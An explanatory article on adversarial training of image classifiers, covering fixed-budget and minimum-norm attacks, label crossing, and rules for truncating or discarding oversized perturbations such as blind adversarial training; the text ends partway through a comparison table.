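# Discarding or truncating large adversarial perturbations during adversarial training

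## What is adversarial training, and why do some of its examples have large perturbations?

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier harder to fool. At each step, an attack algorithm perturbs the inputs so that the current classifier gets them wrong, and the classifier then learns from the perturbed inputs with their original labels. Some attacks keep every perturbation within a fixed size. Others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, and its size varies from tiny to large depending on the image. An image with a large perturbation may really belong to another class while keeping its old label, so some training methods set a maximum size and shorten, discard or replace any perturbation that exceeds it.

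A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values), returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how well the scores match the correct label y, and is small when the classifier gives y a high probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the average loss.

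A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value, that an attack adds to an image x. The result, x + δ, is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation norm measures the size of δ, either as its Euclidean length (ℓ2) or as its largest absolute entry (ℓ∞), and the two values can be very different. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, shifting each by 8 levels out of 255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

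Researchers were at first puzzled that such small changes work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they work mainly because of linearity. For a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. This increase grows with n, even though the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε.

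### Attacks with a fixed budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget ε that most raises the loss on each example. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed examples. The same ε applies to every example throughout training.

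Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so attacks approximate it. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It replaces the loss near x by a straight-line approximation. Among all perturbations with no entry larger than ε, the one that raises this approximation most has the full ε in every entry, with the sign of the gradient there:

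x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α instead of one large step. After each step, it projects the point back into the ε-ball, the set of points within ε of the original. Under ℓ∞, projection clips each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to ε. Under ℓ2, it shortens any δ longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction. This is the same operation as truncation, except that PGD then continues to search.

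For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 (out of 255) and seven PGD steps of size 2, starting from a random point inside the ball. The extra steps matter because networks they trained on single-step FGSM examples with a large ε overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, and had no robustness to PGD.

Danskin's theorem shows that training on the attack's output lowers the min-max objective when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for the networks in question. They support the method with empirical evidence that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

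### Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack instead sets no budget and searches for the perturbation δ with the smallest norm ‖δ‖ that changes the classifier's answer. The best-known example in the cutoff literature is *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which is easiest to understand for a linear classifier with two classes.

Let f(x) = w·x + b, with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where f is zero. The shortest way to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, which is the direction of w, so the perturbation must have the form r = tw for some number t. Since f(x + tw) = f(x) + t‖w‖², setting this to zero gives t = −f(x)/‖w‖², and therefore

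r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

with length |f(x)|/‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then ‖w‖ = 5 and f(3, 4) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The step from (3, 4) is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and ends at (0.6, 0.8), where f is exactly zero. A point on the boundary has not yet changed class, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. This moves the point to (0.552, 0.736), where f is −0.4, just across the boundary.

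At the point (1, 1), the same classifier gives f = 2, and the step has length 0.4, a tenth of the other one. An attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 1 could lower f by at most 5 at either point. That would take the second point across the boundary (from 2 to −3) but leave the first well inside its class (from 20 to 15). DeepFool moves both points across the boundary, however long a step each one needs.

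A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool repeats the step. It approximates f by a linear function at the current point, moves to where that approximation is zero, and starts again from there until the predicted class changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, times 1.02. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap in scores by the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. It then steps towards the nearest rival. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three iterations were usually enough. They also state that the procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

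*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) proposed another minimum-norm attack, DDN, which handles the direction and length of the perturbation separately. Each iteration takes a gradient step to improve the direction, then rescales the perturbation to a target norm. The target starts at 1, then shrinks by 5% if the current point fools the classifier and grows by 5% if it does not. Near the decision boundary, the point alternates between the two sides, and each pair of steps multiplies the norm by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation found. On an undefended network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 100 iterations of DDN gave a mean norm within 5% of that from the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which used about 54,000 gradient computations.

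### Where the large norms come from

A cutoff has little use when the perturbation budget ε is fixed. No perturbation can exceed ε, so a cutoff at or above ε changes nothing, and one below it does little more than shrink the budget. The chosen ε can still be unreasonable. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. But ε is a single number, and an experimenter can check whether it is reasonable by looking at a few perturbed images.

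A minimum-norm attack has no such ceiling, and its perturbations become large for two quite different reasons.

One reason a perturbation can be large is that the example really does lie far from the surface where the classifier changes its answer. This distance is the model margin, and a perfect minimum-norm attack would find a perturbation of exactly that size. Margins differ between examples, as in the toy case above, and successful adversarial training enlarges them, so the attack produces larger perturbations for further training as the model improves. Rony and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 by running three attacks (Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and DDN) on each test image and keeping the smallest perturbation found. The mean ℓ2 norm was 0.13 for an ordinary wide residual network and 0.86 for a network of the same design trained on DDN examples, whose norm they capped at 1.

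The other reason is that the attack can fail to find a small perturbation even when one exists. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation, and where that approximation is poor, it can move the image a long way before crossing a decision boundary. On the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained, DeepFool succeeded on 91.6% of images with a mean ℓ2 norm of 4.96, while the best of the three attacks averaged 1.69. The DeepFool mean excludes the images on which it failed. On their CIFAR-10 model, DeepFool averaged 1.49 and the best attack 0.66. On the ordinary wide residual network, which was undefended, DeepFool averaged 0.51, about four times the best result.

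A cutoff uses only the perturbation's norm, so it cannot distinguish between these causes. If an example's perturbation has a norm of 5, the model's margin there may be 5, or it may be 1.5 and the attack happened to miss a smaller perturbation.

### The model boundary and the true boundary

The boundary discussed so far is the model boundary, the surface where the current classifier's prediction changes. It moves with every update of θ. The true boundary is the surface where the correct label changes, meaning the label an ideal judge would assign. Training does not move this boundary, and nobody knows where it is for real images. An example's true margin is its distance to the true boundary.

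Adversarial training depends on the true margin, which is unknown. The method keeps the label y after adding δ, which is correct only if δ has not moved the input across the true boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this early on, when they compared adversarial training to asking for labels on new points, with a rule that copies the label of the nearby original instead of a human labeller.

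The point (3, 4) has a model margin of 4. If the true boundary lies 10 units away in the same direction, the DeepFool point, at a distance of 4.08, still belongs to the original class. The classifier mislabels it, so training on it with the original label is a useful correction. If the true boundary lies 3 units away, the same DeepFool point belongs to the other class, so the classifier is right and the training label is wrong. The perturbation and its norm are identical in both cases, and only the true margin differs.

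Adversarial perturbations can make copied labels wrong. In one of the DDN examples that Rony and colleagues show for their own robust MNIST model, a 0 has visibly become a 6. The main argument for a cutoff is that if true margins are rarely shorter than some length c, capping perturbations at c keeps most copied labels correct, but c is hard to find.

### How to tell whether a model is robust

Two numbers describe the outcome of adversarial training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation norm. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8 was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

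Robust accuracy is meant to be the share of inputs for which no perturbation within the budget fools the model, but an attack can only measure the share for which it found none. Every failed search counts as robustness, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. The error can be large. With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.5, the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 93.1% against DeepFool alone, but the best of three attacks in tests by Rony and colleagues lowered it to 67.3%.

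PGD can also overstate a model's robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions, so a model can look robust merely because its scores are large.

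Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model's outputs and uses no gradients. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it finds the worst case.

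*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that made AutoAttack the common test of robustness. The leaderboard ranks models at set budgets, including 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. It also lists the best known accuracy for each defence where a stronger attack has lowered the figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ category, where the newest dated from 2024. The top model in that category had 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. The category averages were 53.4% robust and 87.5% clean accuracy, the latter about 7.6 points below that of ordinary models of the same or similar architecture.

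AutoAttack was still the standard in 2026, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* to ranking models at a single ε, since one model can lead at a small budget and trail at a larger one. When they varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. They prefer to run several minimum-norm attacks and plot robust accuracy against ε. The resulting curve is still an upper estimate, because an attack can find a perturbation larger than the smallest one that fools the model, but never a smaller one. Their objection has some force for cutoffs in particular, because a cutoff changes which perturbation sizes a model is trained on. A comparison with fixed-budget training could easily favor one method at a small ε and the other at a large ε.

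## Why might a large perturbation teach the model the wrong thing?

*Blind Adversarial Training* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for limiting the size of perturbations. A large perturbation risks pushing an example across the true boundary while the example keeps its old label. The model's boundary also moves sharply during training, which can make an attack fail or overshoot. The paper's method, BAT, therefore truncates DeepFool perturbations at their mean norm.

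### Crossing the true boundary

A perturbation shorter than an example's true margin cannot change the correct label. A longer one may or may not, depending on its direction.

In the earlier example, DeepFool moved the point (3, 4) by 4.08 units to (0.552, 0.736). If the true boundary is the horizontal line at height 1, the true margin is 3 and the perturbed point has crossed the boundary, so its original label is now wrong. If the true boundary is instead the vertical line 3 units to the right of the starting point, the true margin is still 3, but DeepFool has moved the point away from the boundary and the original label is still correct.

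If the true boundary is flat and lies at distance m from the image, a perturbation of length ℓ crosses it only if ℓ cos φ > m, where φ is the angle between the perturbation and the shortest path to the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, so a random perturbation would have to be about 55 times as long as m to cross. But attacks follow the model's gradients rather than random directions, and if the model has learned anything about what distinguishes the classes, those gradients will point partly towards other classes.

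*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that a perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. In one ImageNet photograph, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random perturbation of the same norm is imperceptible. No threshold on the norm could separate the two. The paper also proves that constructing a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images. Any cutoff based on a simple norm will therefore allow some perturbations that change the class or exclude some that don't.

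When a perturbation crosses the true class boundary, training with the label copied from the original input pushes the model's boundary out past the true one. The model then keeps its old prediction for inputs that now belong to another class, which Tramèr and colleagues call invariance-based adversarial examples. Ordinary robust accuracy cannot detect this error because the test copies labels in the same way. If a 3 is altered into a 5 and the model still classifies it as a 3, the test counts that prediction as correct.

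In a toy problem where the two classes form two circles, Xie and colleagues found that adversarial training with an excessive perturbation budget did not ensure robustness. They attribute this to perturbed examples from the two classes overlapping or touching, which gives the model contradictory labels at the same points.

### A model boundary that moves

The other argument for a cutoff concerns the attack. Xie and colleagues report from numerical experience that training on minimum-norm examples makes the loss gradients unstable. The model boundary then fluctuates dramatically, and the attack produces very many perturbations that are too strong.

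DeepFool's step lengthens as the gradient shrinks, which suggests how this could happen. Suppose that f(x) is 2 and the gradient at x has length 5, as for the earlier classifier at (1, 1), so the step is 0.4. If the next training update leaves f(x) at 2 but flattens the function around x, reducing the gradient's length to 0.1, the step grows to 20. The model boundary may hardly have moved, since f can be flat near x and steep a little further away. If the long step lands in another class, DeepFool stops and returns that step as the perturbation.

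The two arguments support different cutoffs. To prevent label crossing, a cutoff should depend on the true margins, which stay the same throughout training. To catch failed attacks, it should depend on which perturbation sizes are normal for the current model. BAT's cutoff is the mean norm of the current perturbations, so it is better suited to catching failed attacks. It would prevent label crossing only if that mean happened to stay below most true margins.

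There is much more evidence about label crossing than about boundary fluctuations, and some of the earliest comes from the paper that introduced DeepFool.

### The DeepFool fine-tuning experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with four trained networks. Two classified MNIST digits (a small convolutional network called LeNet and a fully connected network), and two classified CIFAR-10 images (another LeNet and a larger network called Network in Network, or NIN). They trained each for five more epochs, or passes through the training set, using only perturbed images and half the original learning rate. The perturbations came from DeepFool in one experiment and from FGSM in the other. They measured robustness as the average length of the perturbation DeepFool needed to change the network's prediction, divided by the length of the image.

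Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by 50% and of NIN by about 40%. Fine-tuning on FGSM examples sometimes lowered robustness, and it increased the test error of all four networks. The table shows these test errors alongside the typical lengths of the two attacks' perturbations. The lengths come from a separate comparison in the same paper, which set FGSM's ε to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of images.

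| Network | DeepFool length / image length | FGSM length / image length | Test error, clean training | Test error after DeepFool | Test error after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

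For LeNet on MNIST, the average FGSM perturbation was as long as the image itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that this excess length made training on FGSM perturbations harmful. Because FGSM and DeepFool perturbations also differ in direction, the team tested the effect of length separately by fine-tuning a network on DeepFool perturbations multiplied by 1, 2 and 3. Magnifying the perturbations lowered the robustness of the fine-tuned network. They suggest that overly long perturbations "can really change the class of the digits", and illustrate this with a 1 that turns into a 7.

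The magnification test is good evidence that the length of a perturbation matters, since the directions came from the same attack each time. It is weaker evidence that label crossing caused the higher test errors, because nobody checked how many of the magnified images had changed class. The paper also suggests that the errors may have risen because heavily perturbed images are unlike anything in the test set, as images rotated or stretched too far would be.

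The test also differs from a cutoff because it lengthened every perturbation, whereas a cutoff shortens or removes only the longest ones. It therefore doesn't show that the longest ones do much harm. The fine-tuning also used no clean images, which may matter. Goodfellow and colleagues, whose loss included both clean and FGSM examples, had reported that adversarial training reduced the MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

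### How far apart are the classes?

True margins on real images are unknown, but the distance between images with different labels is easy to measure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured it for four datasets under the ℓ∞ norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes drawn from ImageNet.

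| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude a few bad examples. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples, including an image that appeared twice with different labels. From Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy images.

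All the distances are greater than 2ε, so no point can receive two different labels at these budgets. By the triangle inequality, two training images that each move by at most ε can meet only if they start at most 2ε apart.

Yang and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated. Suppose every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation shorter than r doesn't change the label, because the example is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves a similar result for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. If two classes are d₀ apart in ℓ2, this classifier is robust to perturbations of up to d₀/2 on the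 training images. For test images, the guarantee holds only as the number of training examples goes to infinity.

Neural networks can fit such labels too. Yang and colleagues trained a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test set and measured 99.99% robust accuracy on it at ε = 0.031. Training on the test set is useless as a defence, but the result shows that contradictory labels do not explain why networks trained without it have much lower robust accuracy.

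### Why separation does not rule out crossing

Suppose two training points with different labels lie on a line at 0 and 10. With a perturbation budget of 4, the first point can move up to 4 and the second down to 6, so they never meet. But if the true boundary is at 3, the first point crosses it when moved to 4, and its original label becomes wrong. A classifier with its boundary at 5 would have perfect robust accuracy on both training points but misclassify everything between 3 and 5.

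Separation measures the distance between examples, but the nearest input with a different correct label may not be in the dataset. A perturbation within ε can therefore change the correct label even when examples from different classes are more than ε apart, as the toy case shows. Hagai and Weiss note that benchmark designers choose ε so that perturbations should preserve the true label, and they treat this as equivalent to assuming that the classes are separated. However, separation follows from label preservation but does not guarantee it.

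Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theorem concerns the full distribution of images, but they measured only the images in the datasets. They say that close pairs might exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. Tramèr and colleagues go further, arguing that even an infinitely large MNIST might not include the ambiguous or altered digits that a human could still label, because MNIST digits are centred and straightened.

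Distances between examples are a limited guide in other ways. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even in a well-separated dataset, an example can be closer to an example of another class than to any other example of its own class. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared variants of MNIST that had been smoothed, scaled or reduced to black and white. Three variants with the same inter-class distance had robust accuracies from 91.3% to 98.6%.

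### Perturbations that change what people see

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether perturbations within common budgets can change the correct label. For each of 100 MNIST test images, an algorithm looked for the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to construct a perturbation within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

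With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic attacks and 26% of the handmade ones changed the image's label. At 0.4, 37% and 88% did. None of the unaltered images changed label. Label collisions are impossible at a budget of 0.3, because twice that budget is 0.6 and the closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart. Even so, at least about a fifth of the sampled images have true margins no larger than 0.3.

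Training attacks such as PGD and DeepFool probably cross the true boundary less often than the study's perturbations did, because they search for mistakes by the current model, while the study's perturbations were designed to change the class that people see. The study therefore shows that harmful perturbations exist within the budget, but not how often adversarial training finds them.

It also reports how often models agreed with the new human labels. On the successful attacks at 0.3, an undefended network agreed 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Another model was proven to have at least 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, measured by the original labels. At that budget, it matched the original label on 96%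 of the automatically generated examples but the human label on 63%. On the handmade examples, it matched the human label 12% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial task to explain how a model can be wrong about so many altered digits and still do well on the test set. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, determines the correct label, so a change of ½ is enough to reach the true boundary. Another feature, equal to +1 or −1, has almost nothing to do with the label in general but matches it closely in the cleaned-up dataset. A model that uses only the unreliable feature can withstand perturbations of 0.99 and score very well on that dataset. Its robustness is excessive, since a change of less than 0.99 can alter the correct label without altering the model's answer. Their real example is the number of bright pixels in a digit, which should be only weakly related to whether the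 digit is an 8 but is fairly predictive in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4.

One of their results complicates the simplest argument for cutoffs, because even networks trained to resist perturbations below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on the invariance-based examples. True labels presumably change much less often at that size than at 0.3, so label changes are unlikely to fully explain the result. A smaller cutoff may reduce excessive invariance without removing it.

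For CIFAR-10, the main evidence is from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a model with 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, then asked people to classify perturbed images that it misclassified. They estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original labels. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes is almost seven times this budget, so here too, wide separation between classes doesn't guarantee that a perturbed image still fits its label. However, the human study was small, and an image that no longer fits its label may be ambiguous rather than clearly in another class.

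Bartoldson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which perturbations fooled people more easily when the attacked network was already robust. If the same holds during training, crossings should become more common as the model improves, especially with minimum-norm attacks, whose perturbations also get larger.

### A dataset with a known true boundary

Human labels are expensive and sometimes ambiguous. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids both problems by introducing Squiggles, a dataset of drawn curves in which the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself. A list of numbers, called the latent code, determines the shape of each curve. A program uses the code to draw a 60 × 60 image and to compute the correct label, so it can recompute the label whenever an attack changes the code.

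Kindermans and Staats trained a network on 66 million curves and attacked it by altering the curves' latent codes. Larger attacks changed the true label more often. The network's accuracy, measured against the recomputed labels, fell to 94.8% at an attack size of 0.075 but did not keep falling as the attacks grew. They explain that a curve pushed far enough can become easier to classify. It may then be an easy example of its new class, and adversarial training, which keeps the original label, would count the network's correct answer as an error.

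True margins also varied widely. About 6% of ordinary test curves were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. A single cutoff short enough to protect the closest curves would be far shorter than necessary for most others.

Ordinary attacks on the pixels, by contrast, mostly caused obvious mistakes of the kind that adversarial training should correct. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The curves the model misclassified were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary curves, and nearly all the perturbed images were unlike anything the drawing program could produce.

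When Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training images, accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves near the true boundary. This fits the idea that label crossing matters more once a model is fairly robust, but they used noise rather than adversarial training. The true boundary is also defined only for latent codes, since most arrangements of pixels are not curves, so the study can't be used to determine how large a pixel perturbation must be to cross it.

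### Where the worry is real

The evidence that large perturbations change what an image shows is strongest for MNIST under ℓ∞, where people saw a different digit in a substantial share of altered images at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. For CIFAR-10, the evidence depends on the budget. At 8/255, one small study gives an estimate of about 10%. At larger budgets, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, and other work in which perturbations of 32/255 could turn images of one class into another. For ImageNet, they give individual examples, such as a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. They add that any dataset with small objects will have the problem under ℓ2, because a perturbation with a small norm can cover the object.

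Cutoffs on DeepFool perturbations usually use the ℓ2 norm, for which the measured class distances rule out much less. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance, so the measurements by Yang and colleagues imply that MNIST classes are at least 0.737 apart in ℓ2. This rules out collisions only for perturbations shorter than about 0.37, half that distance. On the robust MNIST model that Rony and colleagues tested, DeepFool's successful perturbations averaged 4.96, more than thirteen times as long. Some of these may well change the digit, as in the 1 that became a 7, but nobody has counted how many do.

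## How are oversized examples truncated, discarded or replaced?

When an attack returns a perturbation above the cutoff, a training method can shorten it, leave the altered image out of the loss, or train on something else instead. BAT shortens it to the mean norm. Training on the DDN attack shortens it to a preset maximum, and uses the unaltered image if the attack fails. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training leaves the altered image out, though for a reason that has little to do with wrong labels.

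### Blind adversarial training, step by step

Each update of the model under BAT goes as follows.

1. Run DeepFool on every image x to get a perturbation δ. Xie and colleagues allow it ten iterations and keep the usual 2% overshoot.
2. Take the mean ℓ2 norm of these perturbations as the cutoff ε.
3. Truncate every δ longer than ε to εδ/‖δ‖, and leave the others alone.
4. Multiply all the perturbations, truncated or not, by a scale factor ρ = 0.9.
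5. Add the loss on the clean images to the loss on the altered images x + ρδ, both with the original labels, and adjust θ to lower the sum.

BAT computes the mean before truncating any perturbations, so the oversized ones count towards it at full length. Xie and colleagues describe it as the mean over the current adversarial examples, which in ordinary training would be those in the current batch. The added computation is negligible compared with DeepFool's.

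The cut is meant to catch perturbations that DeepFool has badly overestimated, while the scaling should keep altered images from crossing the model boundary, so that images with different labels do not meet there. In the linear case, DeepFool stops at 1.02 times the distance to the boundary, and 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918, so a perturbation that is not cut moves its image about 92% of the way to the boundary. The point (3, 4) in the earlier example would move by 3.67 instead of 4.08, and f would drop from 20 to 1.64, which is still positive. Many of BAT's altered images are therefore not, strictly speaking, adversarial examples, because the current model classifies them correctly.

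DeepFool searches for any change of prediction and ignores the label, so it may move an image that the model already misclassifies into the correct class. BAT's pseudocode does not handle these images separately, although the clean half of the loss still trains the model to classify them correctly.

### The objective that BAT approximates

Xie and colleagues also write the method as a min-max problem:

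min over θ of E [ max over δ of { L(θ, x + ρδ, y) − λ₁‖δ‖ − λ₂(‖δ‖ − ε)₊ } ]

In the last term, (z)₊ is the larger of z and 0, so the term penalizes only length beyond the cutoff. With ε = 1, the total penalty is 0.9λ₁ for a perturbation of length 0.9 and 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ for one of length 3. The λ₁ term favours short perturbations, as a minimum-norm attack does. Xie and colleagues make λ₂ much larger than λ₁. Once λ₂ exceeds the rate at which extra length can raise the loss, going past ε adds more penalty than loss, so the penalty works as a hard limit.

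The algorithm uses DeepFool in place of the loss and the λ₁ term, and truncation in place of the λ₂ term, rather than carrying out this maximisation. The truncated perturbation may not be the best one of length ε, because the best one may point in a different direction and BAT, unlike PGD, does not search again after shortening. The formula also omits the clean loss that the algorithm adds, and it treats ε as given, whereas the algorithm recomputes ε from the perturbations.

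The two settings, ε and ρ, connect BAT to two simpler methods. If ε = 0, truncation shortens every perturbation to nothing, and x + ρδ is just x. The same happens if ρ = 0. Either way, the loss in step 5 becomes

L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x, y) = 2L(θ, x, y)

which has the same minimum as the ordinary loss, so this is ordinary training. If the cutoff is too high to affect any perturbation and ρ = 1, the loss becomes

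L(θ, x, y) + L(θ, x + δ, y)

with δ exactly as DeepFool returned it. This is plain DeepFool training on a mixture of clean and altered images. Intermediate settings give something in between, and BAT picks one of them by fixing ρ at 0.9 and letting the batch determine ε.

Xie and colleagues write ε = 1 for the case where no perturbation is cut. The norms in the BAT paper seem to be on a different scale from those of Rony and colleagues, who measured mean DeepFool norms of roughly 2 to 5 on MNIST. The BAT paper's mean for an ordinarily trained MNIST network is only 0.035. If Xie and colleagues divided each ℓ2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels, no change between two valid images could exceed 1, so a cutoff of 1 would cut nothing.

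### One failed attack can loosen the limit

For example, if a batch of five images has DeepFool perturbations with norms 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0, the cutoff is their mean, 1.0. BAT shortens only the last perturbation, to 1.0, and then multiplies all five by 0.9, which gives norms of 0.18, 0.36, 0.45, 0.81 and 0.90.

Now suppose that the last attack fails more badly and returns a perturbation with a norm of 13.0, while the other four perturbations stay the same. The norms sum to 15.0, so the cutoff rises to 3.0. BAT shortens the last perturbation from 13.0 to 3.0, and the scaling brings it to 2.70. This is three times as long as before, because the failed attack raised the cutoff meant to limit it.

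In a batch of n images, lengthening one perturbation by t raises the mean by t/n. Here the increase is 10/5 = 2, but in a batch of 100 it would be 0.1, so a large batch protects BAT well against rare failures but not common ones. If one attack in every five overshoots to 13.0 and the rest look like the four above, the cutoff will be about 3.0 at any batch size. Overshooting could well be common, since DeepFool's perturbations averaged about four times the best known length on one of the networks that Rony and colleagues tested.

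Limiting norms to the batch mean can also shorten perturbations unnecessarily, because at least one norm exceeds the mean unless all are equal. Without the fifth image, the other four have a mean norm of 0.5, and BAT would shorten the 0.9 perturbation to 0.5 even if all four perturbations were accurate and harmless.

The median is a natural alternative because no single failure can move it far. It is 0.5 for both batches of five, whether the last norm is 3.0 or 13.0. A median cutoff would shorten the last two perturbations to 0.5, and after scaling the batch would have norms 0.18, 0.36, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. But it also shortens nearly half of every batch when the norms are all different. The 0.9 perturbation loses almost half its length, although nothing suggests that the attack went wrong.

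Discarding every perturbation with a norm above the mean would keep the first four and drop the fifth, whether its norm is 3.0 or 13.0. A failed attack then can't contribute a bad example of its own, but its large norm can raise the mean enough to keep another oversized perturbation. In a batch with norms 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 2.5 and 3.0, the mean is 1.32, so the last two are dropped. If the 3.0 becomes 13.0, the mean rises to 3.32, and the 2.5 perturbation stays at full length.

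The table compares these rules with two that use a preset limit, as DDN training and MMA do, here set to 1. All norms are measured before any scaling.

| Rule | Norms kept when the last is 3.0 | Norms kept when the last is 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate at the mean (BAT) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 3.0 |
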